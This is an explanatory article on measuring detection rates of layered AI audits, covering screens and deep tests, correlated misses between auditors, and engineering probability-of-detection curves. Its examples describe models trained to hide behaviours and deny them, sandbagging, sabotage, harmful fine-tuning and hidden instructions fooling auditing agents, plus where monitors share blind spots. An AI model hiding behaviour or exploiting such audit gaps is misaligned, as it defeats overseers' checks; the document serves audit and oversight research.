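# Detection rates of layered AI audits and how to measure them

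## Layered audits and the numbers that describe them

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria that the auditor sets in advance. A layered audit does this in stages. A test that uses few resources, the *screen*, runs on everything, and one that uses more, the *deep test*, runs only on what the screen flags. Hospitals do the same when they use mammograms to decide who needs a biopsy. The auditor needs to define the *fault*, the property they are looking for, before the audit starts, because otherwise nobody can count the faults found or missed.

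Auditors look for different faults in different audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists laws that require audits, including New York City's Local Law 144, under which an independent auditor must check automated employment tools for bias before their first use and every year after. Safety researchers more often look for hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety, and then trained the models not to admit to it. Another fault is sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability by doing worse on a test than it could. This is worrying if the test measures dangerous skills. The plainest fault is unsafe output. Many AI companies let customers fine-tune a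 model (train it further on their own data), and the fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests that the original refused. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an automated auditor for that case in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*.

Thorough audits are expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, roughly and with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit of one leading AI system could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. At $300,000 each, audits of 1,000 model versions would cost $300 million, which is too much to spend on checking customers' fine-tuned models. Cost is a problem even for Egler and colleagues' automated audits, which last around 20 turns each. Egler and colleagues list a lower cost among the things that would make their audits easier to deploy.

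### From question sets to model internals

The cheapest layer to run is a fixed question set. Egler and colleagues use one with 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories. The target model answers them, a second model judges the answers, and the score is the share judged harmful. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are easy to compare. But a question set covers only what its writers thought of. Several faulty models in that study looked fairly safe until the questions took the form that training had tied to the bad behaviour.

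The next layer is automated conversation. *Petri* (Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source tool in which an AI agent expands a short written instruction, called a seed, into a long conversation with the target model and then does a first analysis of the transcript. The tool's coverage depends on its seeds, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the default ones lean towards high-stakes sabotage scenarios, which are a poor way to catch a model that flatters people.

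An investigator agent has more freedom because it chooses each question based on the last answer. The one in *AuditBench* works until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then must commit to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

Human review comes next. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the audits that the AI developer Anthropic runs before a release. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, and one researcher, who had two hours to cover five models, read the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. This is a small layered audit that sorts transcripts. The same combination of automated conversations and manual review was the most labour-intensive part of Anthropic's assessment of models made by its competitor OpenAI.

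Inspecting a model's internals is usually one of the more expensive layers of an audit, but a more expensive layer isn't always better at finding faults. A sparse autoencoder, for example, splits the numbers inside a running model into features that a person can label, such as "criticism of government". Sheshadri and colleagues had to build several stages of filtering before an agent could use this output, and their agent still did best with tools that didn't use the model's internals.

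"Layer" can also refer to the part of a system that a test examines. For example, *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes a five-layer pyramid of tests for business software, from basic infrastructure up to business results. In a layered audit, the layers instead differ in cost, and each determines what the next examines.

How much any layer can find depends on the auditor's access. With *black-box access*, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the intermediate values it computes and, in Brundage and colleagues' definition, its training data. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because any behaviour it reveals is indisputably the system's own. They concede that it can't show what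 developers intend or whether they follow good practice.

In practice, people use these labels more loosely than these definitions suggest, so a reader learns rather little from the label "black-box" alone. Brundage and colleagues class partial views, such as a model's written-out reasoning, as grey-box access, yet their lowest audit level includes that reasoning alongside what they call black-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues apply the black-box label to some techniques that an ordinary chat window does not offer, such as forcing the first words of the model's answer. Egler and colleagues' agent sees no model internals but may read the customer's training data. At a false-flag rate of 1%, an agent that could only read the data caught 23.1% of the faulty cases, compared with 1.4% for an agent that could only question the models.

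### One screen and 1,000 models

In an invented example, a company hosts 1,000 fine-tuned versions of its model, and 50 of them are faulty. Its screen detects 80% of the faulty versions and falsely flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of faulty units that the audit flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-flag rate* is the share of sound units that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. *Prevalence* is the share of all units that are faulty, 5%. *Predictive value* is the share of flagged units that are faulty, 40 of 135, or about 30%. People tend to be surprised that about 70% of the flags are wrong when the audit catches 80% of the faults.

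The formula shows why:

predictive value = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ (detection rate × prevalence + false-flag rate × (1 − prevalence))

In the example, the predictive value is 0.040 ÷ (0.040 + 0.095), or about 30%. Sound models outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% false-positive rate produces more flags than an 80% detection rate. If the same 50 faults were spread over 10,000 models, the same screen would flag 40 faulty models and 995 sound ones, for a predictive value just under 4%. In a trial where half the models are faulty, it would be about 89%. A predictive value measured in a trial therefore applies in the field only if prevalence is the same in both.

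Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The screen classifies 895 of the 1,000 models correctly, but a screen that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

Most screens produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score earns a flag. That threshold, together with the detection rate and false-flag rate that result from it, is the *operating point*. Cen and Alur describe the whole audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption (the system complies, say) puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it, and the threshold fixes how often the auditor will wrongly reject that presumption. Egler and colleagues' agent gives each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10, and they report its detection rate at several false-flag rates:

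| What the agent could use | Detection at 0% false flags | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data, free questions, and a question set adapted to the model | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Which of the last two rows is better depends on the false-flag rate the company can tolerate. If it can tolerate no false flags, the smaller set of tools is much better, but at 1% the full set is better. Detection rates can't be compared without their false-flag rates, because one could raise the detection rate of any screen in the table just by lowering its threshold, without making the screen any better.

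If the company with 1,000 versions ran the full set of tools once on each, at the 1% setting, and got the same rates, it would flag about 28 faulty versions and 9 or 10 sound ones. About three in four flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in three for the original screen, but the tools would miss 22 faulty versions where that screen missed 10. I think that is the worse choice for a first layer if the deep test is any good, since a deep test can clear a false flag but is never run on a model that the screen passed.

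### What the percentage is a percentage of

The 56.2% in the table is a share of audit runs. Egler and colleagues audited each of 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, so the 160 runs on faulty models come from only eight models, and the 100 runs on sound ones from five. If we count models instead, and treat a model as flagged if any of its 20 runs flagged it, the same data give a detection rate of 100%, because each of the eight faulty models was flagged at least once. The false-flag rate rises from 1% to 20%, because the one false flag in 100 runs was on one of the five sound models.

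*AuditBench* has the same feature. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools, and report the share of runs that succeeded. On one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent with ordinary chat tools succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. The detection rate per run was therefore about 6%, but an auditor who did all 16 runs and could recognise the successful one would have found the bias.

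Transcripts and single answers are even smaller units, and a fault that is obvious at one level can be invisible at the next. In Treutlein and colleagues' trial, the automated auditor almost always scored sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. For two of the three sabotaging models, though, neither the automated summary nor the average scores revealed the sabotage, because only a few of the thousands of transcripts were damning. The same auditor would therefore have had a high detection rate per transcript and a low one per model.

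The sensible unit is usually whatever someone will act on. For a company deciding which fine-tuned versions to block, that is the model version. In a layered audit, the unit can change between layers. For example, the screen may flag transcripts, and the expert who reads them may judge the model. Multiplying a per-transcript rate by a per-model rate gives a meaningless result.

Studies also differ in what they count as success. In *AuditBench*, every model is faulty, so the agent only has to identify the fault. It succeeds if a classifier finds the planted behaviour among the agent's ten guesses. This test cannot produce a false-flag rate because it includes no sound models. Egler and colleagues have their agent separate faulty models from sound ones, and they count a score above the threshold as a detection regardless of the agent's explanation. When the agent correctly flagged models with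 the fault it caught least often, it often suspected a somewhat different fault.

Noticing that a model behaves oddly is easier than identifying the behavior. One of the *AuditBench* models grows steadily more excitable as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its transcripts described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, a habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the run counted as a failure. The same run might have succeeded as a screen, which only has to flag odd models for further auditing.

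Some of an audit's apparent errors come from the labels it is scored against. Egler and colleagues' agent sometimes gave high risk scores to fine-tuned models that they had labeled harmless, and they judged some of its reasons fair. For example, one model they had trained on a less widely used language did occasionally comply with harmful requests. Whether that is a false flag depends on whether "faulty" means that someone intended harm or that the safeguards got weaker, so the term has to be defined before anyone counts false flags.

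### Stating how deep an audit went

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the depth of an audit. They want outside auditors to examine whole companies, not just a batch of models, and to cover security against theft and how decisions get made.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | Among the things it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
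| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some non-public information | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
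| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The concealment and fraud in the last column are mostly committed by the company. Concealment by a model of its own abilities is a separate problem, which auditors start to investigate in earnest at AAL-2, where they can use some of the model's internals.

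The scheme usefully requires auditors to state their time and access, which a bare "we found no problems" leaves out, but it does not supply a detection rate. The last column contains expert judgments about kinds of fault, and no level has a measured chance of finding any of them. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 reports three weeks of testing that "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Readers cannot tell from that sentence whether the same three weeks of testing would detect a system with this ability in nine cases out of ten or only one.

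## What happens to accuracy when two tests are combined

Suppose the company with 1,000 fine-tuned versions adds a deep test that detects 90% of faulty versions and falsely flags 2% of sound ones. It can combine this test with its screen in two ways. In *series*, a version counts as flagged only if both tests flag it. Layered audits combine tests in series, because the deep test runs only on versions the screen has flagged. In *parallel*, both tests run on every version, and a version counts as flagged if either test flags it. Medical statisticians call the series method the AND rule or "believe the negative", and the parallel method the OR rule or "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

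The arithmetic is simplest if the tests err independently, meaning that the deep test is equally likely to miss a faulty version whether or not the screen caught it. In series, the screen flags 40 of the 50 faulty versions and the deep test flags 90% of those, or 36. The screen also flags 95 sound versions, and the deep test flags 2% of those, or about 2. In parallel, a version goes unflagged only if both tests pass it. Both tests miss 20% × 10% = 2% of the faulty versions, or 1 of the 50. Both tests pass 90% × 98% = 88.2% of the sound versions, so the other 11.8%, or 112 versions, get a false flag.

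| | Screen alone | Deep test alone | Series | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% | 72% | 98% |
| False-flag rate | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Faulty versions flagged | 40 | 45 | 36 | 49 |
| Sound versions flagged | 95 | 19 | 2 | 112 |
| Predictive value | 30% | 70% | 95% | 30% |

The layered audit finds fewer faults than either test would alone, but 95% of its flags are correct. It works well when a flag leads to something drastic, like cutting off a customer, but poorly when a missed fault does more harm than a false accusation. The parallel design misses only one faulty version, but its flags are no more reliable than the screen's, because the screen produces most of the false ones. It also needs 1,000 deep tests instead of 135.

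Adding more tests lowers the detection rate further in series, where every test must flag a fault, and raises it further in parallel, where one flag is enough. Three independent tests that each detect 90% of faults find 73% of them in series and 99.9% in parallel.

### The screen sets a ceiling

If the company's deep test caught every fault and never raised a false flag, the layered audit would find 40 of the 50 faulty versions, or 80%, because the other ten never reach the deep test. No improvement to the deep test can raise detection above the screen's rate, so an auditor who wants to find more than 80% of the faulty versions has to change the screen.

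The usual way to raise detection is to lower the screen's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises the screen's detection rate to 95% and its false-flag rate to 30%. The screen would be a poor test on its own, but followed by the original deep test, it gives 85.5% detection, and 88% of the final flags are correct. The company has to run about 333 deep tests to get this result. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on neglected tropical diseases, points out that HIV testing works the same way, with a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one to confirm the positives.

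The ceiling also applies to the AI audits in the previous section. If a company screened with one run of Egler and colleagues' agent, with all its tools and a 5% false-flag rate, it could expect to catch at most about 60% of similar faults, however good its follow-up was.

Whether the 72% in the table is correct depends on how the deep test's 90% was measured. Detection in series is always the screen's detection rate multiplied by the deep test's detection rate *among the faulty versions that the screen flagged*. If the auditor measured the 90% on those versions, 72% is correct whether or not the tests err independently. If the 90% comes from a separate study of the deep test alone, 72% is correct only if they do. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives two reasons why people so often assume independence: it simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers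 don't usually report how their tests depend on one another.

### When both tests miss the same faults

There is good reason to doubt that the tests in an AI audit make errors independently. Some of Egler and colleagues' faulty models looked fairly safe until they were asked questions in the form that training had tied to the bad behaviour. If neither the screen nor the deep test asks questions in that form, both are likely to pass the model.

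Let *a* be the chance that the screen misses a faulty version and *b* the chance that the deep test does, here 0.2 and 0.1. Score each test 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The probability that both miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages, *ab*, plus their covariance. The covariance is the correlation *r* multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)). This gives

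P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

At *r* = 0.5, the probability that both tests miss a fault is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, so both tests miss four out of 50 faulty versions rather than one. Detection in parallel is 1 − P(both miss). Detection in series is 1 − *a* − *b* + P(both miss), because subtracting both miss rates, *a* and *b*, removes the shared misses twice.

| Correlation of misses | Both tests miss | Detection in parallel | Detection in series |
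|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 95% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 92% | 78% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The table stops at 0.67 because the tests cannot share more misses than the deep test has. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general limit on the covariance, which is the lower detection rate minus the product of the two rates, here 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. At that limit, the screen also misses every fault that the deep test misses, so the parallel design finds no more than the deep test alone, and the series design finds as many as the screen alone. An auditor who knows only that the correlation isn't negative can therefore say that the series design detects between 72% and 80% of faults.

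If each test's own detection rate stays fixed, tests that share more misses must also share more detections, which leaves fewer faults that only one test catches. The parallel design catches those faults and the series design misses them, so the same correlation lowers the parallel design's detection rate and raises the series design's.

Tests that find different things work well in parallel and poorly in series. *Aggregating multiple test results* gives an example from COVID-19. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then a PCR test, which looks for the virus, will probably be negative. Running both tests in parallel and counting a positive on either catches infections at both stages, while requiring both to be positive, as in series, would miss most of them. An AI company would make the same mistake if it screened models for harmful answers and then gave the flagged ones a deep test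 that looked only for hidden goals. The deep test would clear a model whose only fault was answering harmful requests.

Correlation between the tests raises detection from 72% to 78%, but it also makes the faulty versions that the screen misses harder to find with the deep test. At *r* = 0.5, the deep test confirms 97.5% of the faulty versions that the screen flags, up from 90%. The screen still misses the same ten, and the deep test would catch only six of them if somebody ran it on them, compared with nine for an independent test. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* reports that in general, positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among the first test's positives and less sensitive among its negatives. An auditor who runs the deep test only on flagged versions will observe the 97.5% sensitivity but not the 60% sensitivity among the versions that the screen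 missed.

False flags can also be correlated, which weakens the layered design. Suppose both tests tend to flag the same sound versions, with a correlation of 0.25. Both then flag 1.25% of them instead of 0.2%, so about 12 sound versions are still flagged after the deep test instead of 2. Even if the misses have the same correlation and detection rises to 75%, predictive value falls from 95% to 76%. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, a comparison of tests for glanders in horses, notes that positive covariance shrinks the gain in sensitivity from parallel testing and the gain in specificity from series testing.

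Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the repeat had been independent and equally good, the two tests together would have found 99% of cancers. The actual repeat found 8 of the 10 and missed the one that the first test had missed, so running both in parallel found 9, the same number as the first test alone, and added about 37 false positives per 1,000 patients. The miss rates, 10% and 20%, are the same as in the 1,000-model example, and the correlation between the misses was 0.667, the highest possible at those rates. With only 10 cancers, this is weak evidence about the true correlation. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for errors in the cancer records, they estimated it at 0.56, with a 95% credible interval from 0.07 to 0.93.

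### Common causes

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago because they rely on duplicate equipment for safety. In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail for a shared reason, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. In their reliability lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

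The standard simple model of shared failures uses a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If β is 5%, shared causes alone disable both pumps 50 times in a million, and coincidence adds about one more. The second pump is still worth having, but the pair fails about fifty times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

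The same reasoning works for audits, with misses in place of failures. A *common-cause miss* is a fault that two tests miss for the same reason. In the 1,000-model example at *r* = 0.5, both tests miss four of the 50 faulty versions. If a common cause accounts for the whole correlation, about 3.85 of the four are common-cause misses and the other 0.15 are coincidence. Common-cause misses then make up 77% of the deep test's misses and 38% of the screen's.

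Separate development doesn't necessarily remove common causes of failure. Software engineers have tried to remove them with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system acts on the majority's output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether such programs fail independently.

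Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

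Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Some of the causes were ordinary math mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

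Knight and Leveson note that the programs were short, that most of the programmers had little work experience, and that the result may not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming argued that a better development process would keep failures independent, and cited their own experiments. But the shared mistakes do not seem to come from sloppy management. The programmer with the most real-time experience made several of them, and the instructions had already been used in an earlier experiment that exposed their ambiguities.

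Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee had already made this idea precise in 1985, in a theory of software reliability that gives each input its own difficulty. Under this theory, programs can fail on the same inputs even if they share no code. Similarly, buying the screen and the deep test from different suppliers may not make them independent, because a hidden behaviour that almost never appears is hard for any auditor to find.

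### Auditors that share a model with the system they audit

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI auditors. In its main example, an AI agent matches invoices to purchase orders and flags exceptions, and a second AI agent repeats the check. A miss is a bad invoice that the first agent lets through. If both agents run on the same underlying model, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fools the first will probably fool the second too.

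An audit's independence can be graded from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the audited system (its *substrate*), and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator-appointed auditor gets a 0 overall if it runs the audited company's own model on the audited agent's account of itself.

The table gives the chance that the auditor catches a fault that the audited system missed, based on an assumed beta factor for each substrate grade and an assumed 10% miss rate for each party.

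| Substrate grade | What the two systems share | Assumed β | Chance that the auditor catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| 1 | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| 3 | No component that learned from data | 0.05 | 85.9% |

The analysis starts from the formula for joint misses given above. Its square root can disappear when software converts the paper to plain text, which makes the formula wrong. Two identical auditors that each miss 10% of faults miss the same 10%, so the formula should give 10%, but without the square root it gives 1.8%.

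Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent auditors that *n* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At *r* = 0.5, nine auditors provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more auditors can never raise that figure above 2. The formula is based on how much the auditors' average error varies, so it measures the information a panel provides, not its detection rate.

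The best measurements of *r* for AI systems come from LLM judges, language models that grade other models' output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagree on many of the questions, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But he estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on those questions.

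Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's result to set β at 0.46 for auditors from different vendors. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 expects between 0.005 and 0.05 for electronic systems of different designs. Even 0.46 may be too low for today's best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Among the six leading models they tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one leading model and one smaller open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

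An auditor might therefore get more independence from a weaker model than from a competitor's best one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. But greater independence doesn't always make the combined result more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, adding five open-weight judges to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading judges from different companies was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

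Ghanem and Al-Bander use assumptions to calculate that a conventional internal audit "surfaces 5.9%" of the faults it could in principle see. The audit uses a second agent from the same model family, so it catches 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, and they assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches (0.099 × 0.6 = 5.9%). When they vary the two assumptions over a plausible range, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also assume that half of their fault types leave no trace in logs that the provider or operator can alter, so the audit finds none of those faults. They warn against treating any of these figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

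The ranking of audits in their model is more useful than the percentages. An internal team with a different AI model and tamper-proof records finds at least 51.6% of each type of fault, while an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family can find as few as 8.9%. Companies that hire outside auditors should therefore ask which AI models those auditors use. However, the ranking assumes that audits using different technology miss different faults, and Hossain and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that for the leading AI models.

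Measuring the correlation between pairs of auditors is not enough to predict how a large panel performs. With 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.44, nine auditors all miss 4.6% of faults if the correlation comes from a common cause that makes them all fail. If it comes from some faults being harder to detect than others, all nine miss only 0.9%. The two explanations give the same result for two auditors but different results for three or more, so Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in agents and testing panels of increasing size. Nobody has yet measured a beta factor for AI auditors.

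The closest measurement to a layered audit is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper studies two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which grade answers against a list of criteria without writing any text, and three LLM judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much. In a *cascade*, the classifier decides the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to an LLM judge. In a series design, the second test sees everything the first one flagged. A cascade depends even more than a series design on the second test being right where the first is wrong.

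Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades, in which a cheap classifier decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM judge. The two stages often made the same errors. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, and using each vendor's more expensive model as the second stage did not help much. Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the human graders about how strict to be, since Jev and the LLM judges gave lower scores than people did on most of the graded scales. The cascades did save money, because the cheap classifier could handle many of the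 cases.

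## How engineers measure what an inspection can find

The calculations so far gave each test a single detection rate, as if every fault were equally hard to find. Engineers who inspect aircraft parts, pipes and bridges for cracks can't use a single rate, because long cracks are much easier to find than microscopic ones. They describe an inspection with a *probability-of-detection curve*, or POD curve, which plots the chance of finding a crack against its size.

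The usual guide to measuring what an inspection can find is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009). Nondestructive evaluation means examining a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows. In early trials of these methods, engineers divided the number of cracks found by the number present and reported one percentage. That percentage depends on which cracks the trial includes. Suppose an inspection finds 11% of cracks at 0.5 mm, 50% at 1 mm, 89% at 2 mm, 96% at 3 mm and 98% at 4 mm. It would find 50% of the cracks in a trial with equal numbers of the three smallest sizes, but 94% in a trial with equal numbers of the three largest. Detection rates for AI audits have the same weakness, whatever the equivalent of crack size is in an AI system.

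Engineers then tried grouping the cracks by size and calculating the percentage detected in each group. Narrow groups held too few cracks to give a reliable percentage, and wide groups hid differences between crack sizes. A fitted curve avoids this trade-off because every crack in the trial helps determine the whole curve.

### Setting up an inspection trial

The organisers need specimens, which are pieces of metal with cracks of known size. To make one, they cut a small notch in the metal, load it repeatedly until a fatigue crack grows from the notch, and then machine the notch away. They use real cracks because instruments respond differently to notches. They measure the crack's length under magnification and break open some of the specimens to check the depth. The preparation can still make a trial too easy. Machining smears metal over the crack, so organisers sometimes load the specimen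 again to reopen it, and dye then enters more easily than it would in a part fresh from the workshop.

The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 cracked sites if the inspection gives only a hit or a miss, and at least 40 if it gives a measurable signal. It also recommends at least three times as many sound sites as cracked ones. Without sound sites, an inspector could score well by reporting a crack everywhere, and nobody could count the false calls (the engineers' term for false flags). Cracks that everyone or no one finds add little information, so the most useful sizes are those where the chance of detection rises with crack size. Trials tend to include too many large cracks because small ones are hard to make.

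Inspectors should work as they normally do, in their usual workplace and with their usual procedure. The organisers pick them at random from everyone qualified to do the job, because testing only the best inspector would not show how well the others perform. They also keep the inspectors from becoming familiar with the specimens and, as far as possible, randomise the order of the inspections. The trial aims to find the largest crack that the inspection can miss, which matters more for safety than the smallest one it can find.

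Good specimens are expensive, but inspecting the same ones several times is no substitute for having more of them. The Department of Defense explains why with a barrel of apples. If five inspectors look at one apple and all call it red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than the first inspector did. Repeated inspections do show how consistent the inspections are, but four inspections of 92 cracks, as in one of the handbook's examples, should count as a sample of 92 cracks rather than 368.

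### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

Alan Berens and P. W. Hovey laid much of the groundwork for fitting these curves in reports for the US Air Force in the early 1980s. For hit-or-miss results, engineers usually fit this one:

POD(*a*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *a*)))

Here *a* is the crack size, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are fitted to the trial data. The formula implies that the odds of detection, the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss, are exp(*b*₀) × *a* to the power *b*₁. If *b*₀ = 0, *b*₁ = 3 and *a* is in millimetres, the odds are *a*³. At 1 mm the odds are 1 to 1, so the inspection finds half of such cracks. A 90% chance of detection means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a crack of ∛9 ≈ 2.08 mm. The percentages in the example above come from this curve.

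The coefficient *b*₁ sets how steep the curve is. At *b*₁ = 3, doubling a crack's length multiplies the odds of finding it by eight. A perfect inspection would miss everything below some critical size and find everything above it, so its curve would be a vertical step. An inspection that flagged marks of every size would be useless, because it wouldn't distinguish dangerous cracks from scratches.

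Engineers estimate *b*₀ and *b*₁ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the trial's results most probable. For any candidate curve, the probability of the results is the product of POD(*a*) for each crack the inspectors found and 1 − POD(*a*) for each crack they missed. Under the curve with *b*₁ = 3, a miss at 1 mm contributes a factor of 0.5 and a miss at 4 mm only about 0.015, so a single missed 4 mm crack would make the fitted curve flatter. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a procedure for this analysis, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023).

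### When the instrument gives a signal

Many instruments produce a number for each site. An eddy-current probe, for example, induces currents in the metal and measures how a crack disturbs them. Engineers write *a* for the crack's true size and *â* ("a-hat") for the signal, and plot one against the other. If the points lie along a straight line when *a* is on a logarithmic scale, the model is

*â* = *c*₀ + *c*₁ ln *a* + random error

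The engineers then choose a decision threshold and count any signal above it as a detection. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the chance that a crack's signal clears the threshold is

POD(*a*) = Φ((ln *a* − μ) ÷ σ), where μ = (threshold − *c*₀) ÷ *c*₁ and σ = τ ÷ *c*₁

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A crack has a 50% chance of detection at the size where the line crosses the threshold, because half of the signals at that size fall above the line.

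Suppose an invented probe has *c*₀ = 200, *c*₁ = 100 and τ = 50, and its signals from sound metal average 100 with a standard deviation of 60. A threshold of 200 detects 50% of 1 mm cracks and 90% of 1.90 mm cracks, and gives false calls at 4.8% of sound sites. Raising the threshold to 250 cuts false calls to 0.6%, but a crack must then be 3.13 mm long to have a 90% chance of detection. An AI auditor faces the same trade-off when choosing a threshold for a risk score.

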